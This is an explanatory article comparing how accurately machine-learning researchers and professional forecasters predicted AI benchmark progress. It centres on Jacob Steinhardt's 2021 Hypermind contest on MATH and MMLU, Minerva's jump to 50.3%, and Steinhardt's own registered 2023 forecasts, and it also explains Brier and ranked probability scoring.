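# How accurately machine-learning researchers predict AI progress, compared with forecasters

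## Who is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when, usually with probabilities. Most come from researchers who build AI systems and from forecasters who know less about the technology but have practice making numerical predictions about uncertain events. Many of these predictions have now come due, so the two groups' accuracy can be compared. In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), wrote that the median researcher in the field had probably misjudged recent progress even more badly than a group of paid forecasters who had just missed by a wide margin. Testing that claim requires first defining "researchers" and "forecasters", because each term covers people with very different incentives and amounts of spare time.

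### The groups

Machine-learning researchers' recorded forecasts come mainly from surveys. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. The organisers do not try to find good forecasters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that for the 2023 round they identified about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and offered each $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. The other rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

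According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitations are deliberately vague so that people with strong views about AI risk have no special reason to reply. The 2023 email gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the questions and receive $50 whether or not their answers turn out to be right. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

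*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers by a separate team. The team wrote to all 2,652 authors from two major conferences held the previous year, and 20% replied. Those who replied had somewhat lower citation records than those who did not, though the team found no worrying bias overall.

Experts who enter tournaments and panels are a different population. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) advertised for volunteers in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They asked for people who had studied existential risks "formally or informally" and could give at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. They offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Researchers who sign up on these terms are unusual among their peers.

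The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, recruited differently for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) it began in 2025, inviting prominent people by name. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panelists receive $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. Of the 339 experts who had completed at least one survey, 76 were computer scientists and 76 worked in the AI industry. The rest were economists and policy specialists, so an "AI expert" in such a study may never have trained a model. Employees of the top AI labs, who see systems before the public does, made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this by giving their answers more weight, which changed the headline results very little.

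Superforecasters are generalists with a proven forecasting record. The name comes from a series of tournaments on geopolitical and economic questions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers for the tournaments, picked out the most accurate 2% and put them in teams. The company Good Judgment Inc. also holds open contests and adds the best performers to its list of superforecasters. Some writers use the word loosely for anyone with a good general record, and the paid forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were not all superforecasters in the strict sense. In LEAP, superforecasters are paid half as much as the experts and spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts.

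Open crowds are groups of forecasters that anyone can join. The best known is on Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Most forecast for points and reputation, though some contests offer prize money. A smaller crowd answered a survey on AI progress in 2025, which was open for seven weeks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (AI Digest, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Visitors to such pages tend to follow AI closely, and some are machine-learning researchers, so open crowds overlap with the researchers they are compared with.

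These differences in pay and effort complicate every comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites earlier experiments in which people forecast more accurately when their reward depended on accuracy. If researchers in a fifteen-minute survey do worse than superforecasters in a four-month tournament, they may know less about forecasting, or they may just have spent less time on it.

### What they forecast

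Much of the evidence concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems on which developers measure their systems. Two come up again and again.

MATH, which Steinhardt's own research group released in 2021, consists of problems in the style of school mathematics competitions. The system must produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from. A typical problem might read: "How many positive integers below 100 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5?" (The answer is 7.)

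MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, from law to medicine. A question in its style might read, "A firm in a perfectly competitive market finds that its marginal cost is rising and already exceeds the market price. To increase its profit it should (A) raise its price, (B) produce less, (C) produce more, (D) advertise." The answer is B. With four options, blind guessing scores about 25%, but on MATH it scores close to zero, so the same score means different things on the two tests.

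A benchmark forecast gives a score for a certain date and usually resolves, meaning that the outcome settles it, within a few years. A milestone forecast gives the probability that a one-off event, such as an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, will happen by a certain date, and that probability can depend heavily on the detailed rules for what counts. LEAP's members, for example, estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% is so low largely because the institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so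 it is not mainly a judgment of AI's mathematical ability.

Long-range timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some very general level of ability. ESPAI asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, contrasts this with an older survey's less demanding definition, under which a machine had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, estimate that framing alone shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet, and any judgement of how far to trust them has to rely on benchmarks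 and milestones.

### Scoring a yes-or-no question

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on weather forecasting. For *n* questions, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and let *x* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

Brier score = (1/n) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²]

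A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some tournaments also add the squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles all of these numbers.)

Suppose that two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer three questions about the coming year.

| Question | Outcome | Ana's probability | Ana's squared gap | Ben's probability | Ben's squared gap |
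|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will any model pass 60% on MATH? | Yes | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will an AI system win Olympiad gold? | No | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Will any model pass 80% on MMLU? | Yes | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.10 | 0.8100 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | 0.087 | | 0.272 |

Ben came closer on two of the three questions, but one confident mistake made his overall score much worse. He would have done better to say 50% each time. Real scores are skewed in the same way. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gives expert forecasters a median Brier score of 0.0225 over 157 questions but a mean of 0.1573, as one would expect from many good forecasts and a few that were badly wrong.

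The squaring has a purpose beyond punishing big misses: it makes honesty the best policy. If Ana believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, her expected score on that question is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on what she reports, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or hedging can only worsen her expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

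Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions means little, because everyone scores better on easy questions. The scores also combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but almost useless, because the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

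Calibration takes many questions to establish, and it is harder to establish for AI forecasts because their outcomes are correlated. If language models improve faster than people expect, they will probably beat the forecasts on MATH, on MMLU and at the Olympiad in the same period. Ten such misses carry less information about calibration than ten misses on unrelated subjects.

### Scoring a number

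For a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a spread of possible results. A forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile of the spread, and a 50% chance of falling below the median. Once the actual score is known, one can see where it fell in the spread. A result at the 41st percentile is ordinary, a little under the median. A result at the 99th percentile is a surprise, because the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to anything that high or higher. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a result that high about once in a hundred questions.

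A forecast is judged on the width of its range as well as the closeness of its central guess. Suppose Ben expects a score of 38% on MATH and is 90% sure that it will fall between 33% and 43%. Ana expects 35%, with a 90% range from 10% to 60%. The result is 50%. Ben's central guess was closer by three points. But if both spreads are bell-shaped, Ben gave a score that high less than a 0.1% chance, while Ana gave it about 16%.

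A common rule for such questions, the continuous ranked probability score, splits the number into a series of yes-or-no questions ("Will it pass 40%? 41%? 42%?") and adds up the squared gaps. It gives Ben 10.3 and Ana 9.0, where lower is again better. If the result had been 40%, Ana's wider forecast would have scored worse than Ben's, at 4.2 to his 1.2.

### Why a group's median beats most of its members

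On any single question, a group's median guess is at least as accurate as the guesses of half the members. If the result is above the median, everyone who guessed at or below the median was at least as far off as the median was. If the result is below, the same is true of everyone who guessed at or above it. Individuals have no such guarantee, and a person who lands in the better half on one question often lands in the worse half on the next. Over many questions, the median tends to be more accurate than nearly everyone in the group.

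The median of a group's forecasts can be more accurate than any one member. Suppose three people answer two questions, and the correct answer to both is 50. They guess 30, 45 and 70 on the first question and, in the same order, 80, 40 and 55 on the second. Their average errors are 25, 7.5 and 12.5. The median guess is 45 on the first question and 55 on the second, for an average error of 5.

In the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the middle of the field to the top sixth. The median is also fairly robust to bad forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested keeping only the most promising ten or twenty of thirty forecasts on each question. Several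 ways of choosing them barely helped, in part because some of the weak forecasts already had little effect on the median.

A fair test compares one group's median with another's, because a crowd's median has an advantage over any single professor, however much the professor knows. "The median machine-learning researcher" means the middle answer among people who publish in the field. A different person may give that answer on each question, and over many questions it will usually be more accurate than a typical researcher alone.

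However, pooling forecasts removes only the errors on which people differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the standard argument for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent, unbiased judgements. If nearly everyone in a group underestimates how fast progress will be, the median forecast will be too slow as well, and adding more people with the same opinion doesn't correct it.

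## The 2021 benchmark contest and the claim about researchers

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest to predict AI progress. It ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for it. Four of the six questions were about benchmarks. For each of these, contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among the four dates with more money for the later ones. Entries closed at the end of September.

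Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, such as someone pushing a cup across a table. The fourth, CIFAR-10, is a collection of tiny photographs that a system must sort into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Steinhardt's group chose an adversarial version, in which an attacker makes small changes to each photograph to fool the system, so a high score means that the system is hard to fool.

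| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Result inside the crowd's 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% range. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss at least two only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU scores tend to rise together, so the two misses are not fully independent evidence of poor calibration. The size of the error on MATH is stronger evidence. According to a 2023 essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

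The crowd expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the 2022 result came about three years early. The 2025 forecast was also far too low. *RIMO* (2025), a paper introducing a harder mathematics benchmark, reports that leading systems were solving more than 90% of MATH problems by 2025.

Progress was slower than the crowd expected on only one benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10. This worried Steinhardt, who took it as a sign that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety.

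### How the best MATH score went from 7% to 50%

Steinhardt was one of eight researchers who created MATH. When they released it in March 2021, the best language model they tested scored 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

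Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, estimated how large a language model would have to be to match the student who disliked mathematics. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching the student's 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or around 10³⁵ parameters. They called this impractical and concluded that large gains would probably require new algorithms.

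Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters, nearly 200 billion trillion times fewer than that. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started with PaLM, an existing general-purpose Google language model that scored 8.8% on MATH, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary methods of cleaning web text often destroy the formatting of formulas, so that an exponent can become an ordinary digit, but the team preserved it. The extra training raised the score to 33.6%.

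The rest of the gain, from 33.6% to 50.3%, came from majority voting. Minerva solved each problem 64 times, with some randomness in each attempt, and the team counted only the most common final answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only a few to get it right. If 20 of the 64 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 44 are scattered over thirty different wrong answers, the correct answer wins the vote even though most attempts failed.

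Minerva also wrote out its solutions step by step, after seeing four worked examples. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried something similar in 2021 and found that their models did worse when made to write out a solution before answering. A forecaster who read the MATH paper carefully would have had reason to dismiss a technique that worked well a year later.

The high score doesn't seem to have come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that a smaller version of Minerva had solved with high confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, and its accuracy did not consistently fall.

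Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts resolved. Steinhardt was told that this was a coincidence. If the announcement had come a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The crowd would instead have been badly wrong a year later, because it expected only 21% by June 2023. Google had not released Minerva, but a model that OpenAI already offered to the public also beat the 2022 forecast, scoring 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it. The size of the 2022 error was partly luck, but the crowd was underestimating progress either way.

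### Whether the forecasters were careless

Steinhardt himself raised several doubts about whether the forecasters made a serious attempt. Between 60 and 70 people competed for each benchmark's $5,000, or about $20 per person for each date. The first year paid even less, because only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 depended on the 2022 results. That was roughly $500 per question, so the average contestant could expect to win about $8 for predicting the 2022 MATH score. The contestants may also have been better at geopolitics than at AI. Steinhardt later wrote in an online discussion that they seemed either not to be especially good at AI questions or not to have tried very hard.

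Hypermind's software was another possible cause. On some questions it limited how wide a forecast could be, so a contestant who was very unsure couldn't enter a wide enough range. The ranges would then be too narrow even if every contestant was well calibrated.

Steinhardt answered these doubts with two other sets of forecasts. One came from Eli Lifland, who entered the contest and published his predictions in 2021. He was not strictly a superforecaster, but he had a strong general record, including first place overall on the forecasting site INFER. He had thought about the MATH question and found the crowd's numbers too high. He predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress. The 2022 MATH result fell outside the crowd's range and even further outside his.

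Lifland, who had complained about the limits on width when he entered, did not reach the limit on the 2022 MATH question. With better software he would have given high scores somewhat more weight, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have included the result if the software had let him widen it. The software may explain part of the miss on MMLU, but it explains very little of the miss on MATH.

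The other forecast came from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, using software that allowed a probability distribution of any shape. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Samotsvety's forecast was for a different year, so it can't be scored directly against the 2022 result. Steinhardt assumed that 50.3% would have been much further into the upper tail of a forecast the group made for 2022, which seems safe. The crowd's median for June 2025 was 52%, while Samotsvety's median for 2026 was below 50.3%. So Samotsvety expected slower progress than the contestants whom Steinhardt suspected of not trying, even though it was better paid, was more interested in AI and had no limits on its forecast.

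These two checks are not fully independent, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. Still, they make it hard to attribute the forecasting error to low pay or bad software. They also suggest that people who thought harder about the problem found more reasons to be pessimistic.

Other evidence available in 2021 suggested faster progress. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland writes that he gave too little weight to how quickly scores tend to rise after a new language benchmark appears. On SuperGLUE, an earlier set of language tests, systems overtook the human score in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans also said that forecasts should have covered a wider range because hardly anyone had tried to do well on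 MATH by the time of the contest. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so in hindsight. Lifland added that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, drew many of them to the subject.

Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, slightly above average, despite his misses on MATH and MMLU. He warned against concluding too much from a few questions. An earlier analysis of AI predictions on Metaculus had found weak signs that the crowd made the opposite error and expected more progress than occurred.

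### Steinhardt's argument about researchers

After the first results came in, Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. He acknowledged that no researchers had registered predictions in advance, so he reasoned from his own case. In 2021 he had thought the forecasters' numbers for MATH were surprisingly high, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. If so, most of them would have predicted even lower scores than the forecasters, whose predictions were already far too low.

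The forecasters' prediction of 12.7% and the result of 50.3% are on record. If Steinhardt's forecast was lower than the forecasters', and the median researcher's was lower still, then the median researcher's was the furthest from the result. This argument treats each forecast as a single number, and Steinhardt had to estimate both his own forecast and the median researcher's.

The evidence for *s* < *f* is the best part of the argument because Steinhardt recorded it before he knew the outcome. In August 2021 he said the forecasts projected faster progress on both mathematics and specialised knowledge than he would have expected. The forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 especially struck him, and he was not sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%.

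But he gave no forecast of his own for 2022, and the number that surprised him was for 2025. Someone could easily think that 52% in four years was too high and 12.7% in less than one year was about right. He also wrote that he assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong, which Lifland thought at the time was deferring to the crowd too much. His surprise was therefore a first impression that he had already partly abandoned, and a forecast he made after seeing theirs might have been close to theirs.

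There is much less evidence for *r* < *s*. Steinhardt described his expectations as "somewhat more aggressive" than those of the median researcher, and some of his students thought they were "much more aggressive". Either description is enough for the argument, but if the gap was small, the median researcher might have done only slightly worse than Steinhardt. The students may also have been comparing him with a few people they knew, and they were judging his general outlook, not his view of MATH.

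One reader of Steinhardt's post remembered him differently, as having once argued at a meeting that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability in every area, was 80 years away. The reader didn't say when the meeting took place, and a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks while thinking that general intelligence is distant. Even so, the disagreement shows how much the argument depends on people's impressions of one professor.

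Steinhardt was also an unusual case to reason from, because he had helped create MATH. People who design a benchmark to be difficult have probably looked closely at what current systems can't do, and may expect it to stay difficult for longer than their colleagues do. If so, Steinhardt could be optimistic about AI in general and still be more pessimistic than the median researcher about MATH.

The original MATH paper, which had eight authors, gives the claim some support from more than one person. It stated that, if trends continued, larger versions of existing models would not solve the benchmark "in the foreseeable future". The paper appeared before the contest began, so hindsight did not affect the statement. However, the statement was conditional, gave no date or probability, and allowed for the possibility of better methods. Minerva did depend on better training data and a better way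 of using the model, as well as on size. The statement may have been technically correct about scale while misleading readers about how soon the score would rise.

Even if Steinhardt's colleagues expected slower progress than he did, they would have been less accurate only on some questions. The forecasters were 3.8 points too high on adversarial CIFAR-10, so researchers with somewhat lower expectations would have been more accurate. Lower expectations would also have been more accurate on MATH that year if Google had announced Minerva on 1 July. The argument that researchers were less accurate because they expected slower progress applies to MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks on which language models improved rapidly.

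It also doesn't account for how wide each forecast would have been. A researcher might have given a 90% chance that the MATH score would be 10% and a 10% chance that a breakthrough would take it to 50%. This researcher's median would be lower than the crowd's. Yet under the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, the researcher would get 32.7, compared with about 35.9 for a bell-shaped forecast centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of three points. Steinhardt said that his own estimate would have been very uncertain. If his colleagues were similarly uncertain, they might have scored better than the crowd, whose ranges the software had helped to narrow.

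Steinhardt said only that the median researcher was "probably" more wrong than the forecasters, and on MATH and MMLU that is still a reasonable guess. His evidence is too limited to estimate by how much. To beat the forecasters' central guess on MATH, the median researcher would have had to predict that the best score would nearly double within a year, on a test that its creators had described as out of reach for larger models. Some researchers at Google presumably expected large gains, since they trained Minerva, but they were a small team working on exactly this problem.

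### Remarks about what AI would not be able to do

Steinhardt also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what machine-learning models could do, and that he had been a little worried about this himself. A year later he added, in *AI forecasting two years in*, that the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

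Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), announcing Google's Minerva model, similarly wrote that people often believed such problems would require major advances in model design and training, or perhaps a more profound change of approach. They did not say who believed this or how many. They also had a reason to stress how difficult others thought the task was, since it made their result more impressive.

The 2023 essay on Planned Obsolescence collects more remarks of this kind, mostly about ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within a year of the contest's first results. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent machine-learning researchers, told a US Senate hearing that he and many others had been surprised by the leap that systems like ChatGPT had made. The essay's author, who awarded grants to researchers, had heard many academics say much the same in private. Several who had already used ChatGPT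 were still surprised by how well GPT-4 could program and reason.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further, saying that he had once expected it to take hundreds of years to build anything even remotely like a human mind, and that the speed of recent progress had caught him completely off guard. His remark is the most dramatic in the essay, but he is not a machine-learning researcher, so it is little evidence of what the median researcher expected.

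The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, made a similar judgment about a harder test. FrontierMath, released in November 2024, is a set of math problems that can take specialists hours or days. Tao looked at some of them and expected AI to need at least several years to solve them. By the end of 2025 the best score on the benchmark was about 41%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The problems vary widely in difficulty, so the score doesn't show whether AI had solved the ones Tao saw. Tao's expertise in mathematics let him judge how hard the problems were for people, but predicting when a machine would solve them is a different skill.

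Public remarks made before the outcome, like Tao's, are more useful than recollections, though they rarely include a probability. People who were surprised by a result are more likely to mention it than people who expected it, so a collection of recollections will make surprise look more common than it was. People also don't reliably remember how confident they felt. Even well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, so being surprised doesn't show that someone forecast badly.

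The anecdotes are still some evidence. Experts generally don't like to admit that developments in their own field surprised them, so Bengio's admission counts for more than an outsider's would. The remarks also agree with each other, and together they make it very likely that many researchers underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022.

The 2021 contest results can't show that researchers were more wrong than forecasters, because the forecasters were surprised too. Comparing the two groups requires numerical predictions from both on the same questions, made before anyone knows the answers. The essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence reports that a search for other advance predictions by machine-learning researchers on these benchmarks found none comparable to Steinhardt's. Steinhardt had seen the problem in 2022, when he suggested that researchers who wanted to defend their honour should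 register forecasts for the following year. He registered his own that July.

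## The second year, when a researcher registered forecasts

Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Google announced Minerva. He predicted the best scores on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023, under the same rules as the original contest. Any score that a research paper or an AI company reported would count, provided nobody had trained the system on the test problems. Steinhardt would also judge unclear cases on MATH, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy" because he had made a forecast himself.

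### A forecast from a one-hour meeting

In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt explains how he reached his numbers. His research group spent an hour listing considerations, looking up facts, and writing down first forecasts, then discussing and revising them. He credits five colleagues with most of the considerations, including Collin Burns, who had helped create MATH. The forecast therefore had some of the advantage a group has over one person.

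The group estimated the MATH score in several ways, including by extending the trend. Steinhardt calculated that the best score had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that pace. But scores on other benchmarks had usually jumped and then risen more slowly, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%. The group also listed improvements that someone might make to Minerva and guessed how much each would add. The median gain was 21 points, which also gave 71%.

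These estimates assumed that somebody would try, so Steinhardt also estimated the chance that nobody would. He counted six leading papers on language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that large projects on mathematics were rarer, with a 33% chance of none in a year. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He doubled this to 12% because he thought the two would tend to occur together and because the builders of a new model might not test it on MATH.

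The researcher's first median forecast was 71%. He then looked at Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74%, and raised his own to 73%. In his final forecast, he gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%.

On MMLU, the record of 67.5% belonged to Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind. Chinchilla scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a model that combined the strengths of both would score about

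67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would build such a model within the year. He added the further progress he expected, allowed for the possibility that no leading model would appear, and arrived at a median of 82%.

### The results in June 2023

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
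| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

*AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU, but neither result was a surprise. Deferring to Metaculus had made his MATH median less accurate, moving it from 1.4 points too high to 3.4.

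The researcher judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Its forecasters expected a little more progress than he did, and his larger error was on MMLU, where his forecast was too low.

Hypermind's forecasters could revise their predictions until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt had published his. He thought they did better than he did on MATH, because their range was narrower and still included the result. The MMLU result was far above their range, as it had been the year before. Steinhardt had written in July that Hypermind's MMLU forecast of 72.5% seemed too low, since combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

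A forecaster who took part in both Hypermind and the XPT suggested some reasons in a comment on Steinhardt's post. Hypermind's traders seemed less informed, and the site displayed current scores, so people who knew little may have guessed too close to those scores. The commenter also asked whether the crowd's forecast still included 2021 predictions that nobody had updated. This forecaster had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did. People with that kind of access can make excellent forecasts without any forecasting skill, but the forecaster then skipped the MMLU question in both contests, so the crowds did not benefit.

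### Where the gain on MATH came from

Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could check whether any forecast he got right was right for the wrong reasons, as well as how accurate the numbers were.

A team at OpenAI set the record on MATH in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text, taught the model to write each step of a solution on a new line, and took a majority vote over many solutions, as Google had done with Minerva. Steinhardt compared the gains he had expected with his estimate of what each change had contributed.

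| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 (points) | Estimated in 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than majority voting to choose among solutions | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
| Further training on more mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
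| More general training text | Not considered | 2 |

His estimates for 2023 add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3.

He had underestimated how much performance would improve with model size. Google had built Minerva on PaLM, a model trained on too little text for its size, and he had expected that correcting this would be too expensive for anyone to do soon. GPT-4 was probably trained on enough text for its size, and it was probably larger than PaLM as well. He had also forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, which further improves performance.

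He had not considered that a new model could be worse than Minerva in some respects. The OpenAI team used 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematics, while Lewkowycz and colleagues used 26 billion for the largest version of Minerva. The effect of this difference is hard to judge because the OpenAI team said its data was better filtered, and GPT-4's original training may already have included a lot of mathematics.

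The largest gain probably came from a step the team took for convenience. To get solutions in the right format, the team had GPT-4 solve practice problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers and trained the model on those. Steinhardt thought this had also made the model better at mathematics. Huang and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2022 and raised a model's score on a set of easier problems from 74% to 82%. Steinhardt had expected better step-by-step reasoning to help, but mostly through better instructions to the model rather than further training.

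The same paper also reported the improvement that Steinhardt had considered most promising, a better way to choose among a model's answers. Minerva's majority vote often discarded a correct answer. For a mid-sized version of the model, at least one of 256 attempts was correct on 68% or more of the problems, but the vote was right on only 43%. The OpenAI team trained a second model to grade each step of a solution, then chose the solution with the best grades. This method scored 78.2%, which was 8.6 points above majority voting and close to the 8 points that Steinhardt had found easy to imagine. The result was not eligible under the rules, however, because the team had used 4,500 of MATH's test problems to train the grader.

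If the MATH result had been eligible, it would have fallen at about the 64th percentile of the researcher's forecast, and his forecasts for both benchmarks would have been too low.

The 69.6% score has a margin of error of about four points either way because the team tested its methods on 500 problems. The true score could be anywhere from about the 32nd to the 52nd percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so the 41st percentile is only a rough estimate.

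Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, but the match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training details, so he had to guess how much each change contributed. For the balance between size and text, he reused his 2022 estimate of 4 points, so the agreement in that row doesn't confirm anything.

### An early check on the XPT groups

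The XPT had also asked its AI experts and superforecasters about MATH and MMLU, but for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not yet score their answers in August 2023. He compared them with Metaculus's forecast for 2024 at the time, which he used in place of the actual results. Its medians were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd had a year more information than the XPT participants, and its previous forecasts had been good.

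He then looked at the probability, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 result would be above each group's 95th percentile. This probability should be near 5% if the group's forecast was well calibrated.

| Forecast from 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No figure given |

By this measure both groups had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts were worse. The experts' median for MATH was 80%, close to Steinhardt's 80.7%. Their forecasts differed mainly at the 95th percentile, which was 95% for the experts and 97.5% for Steinhardt. He attributed the difference to practice, since most new forecasters don't realise how wide their ranges need to be.

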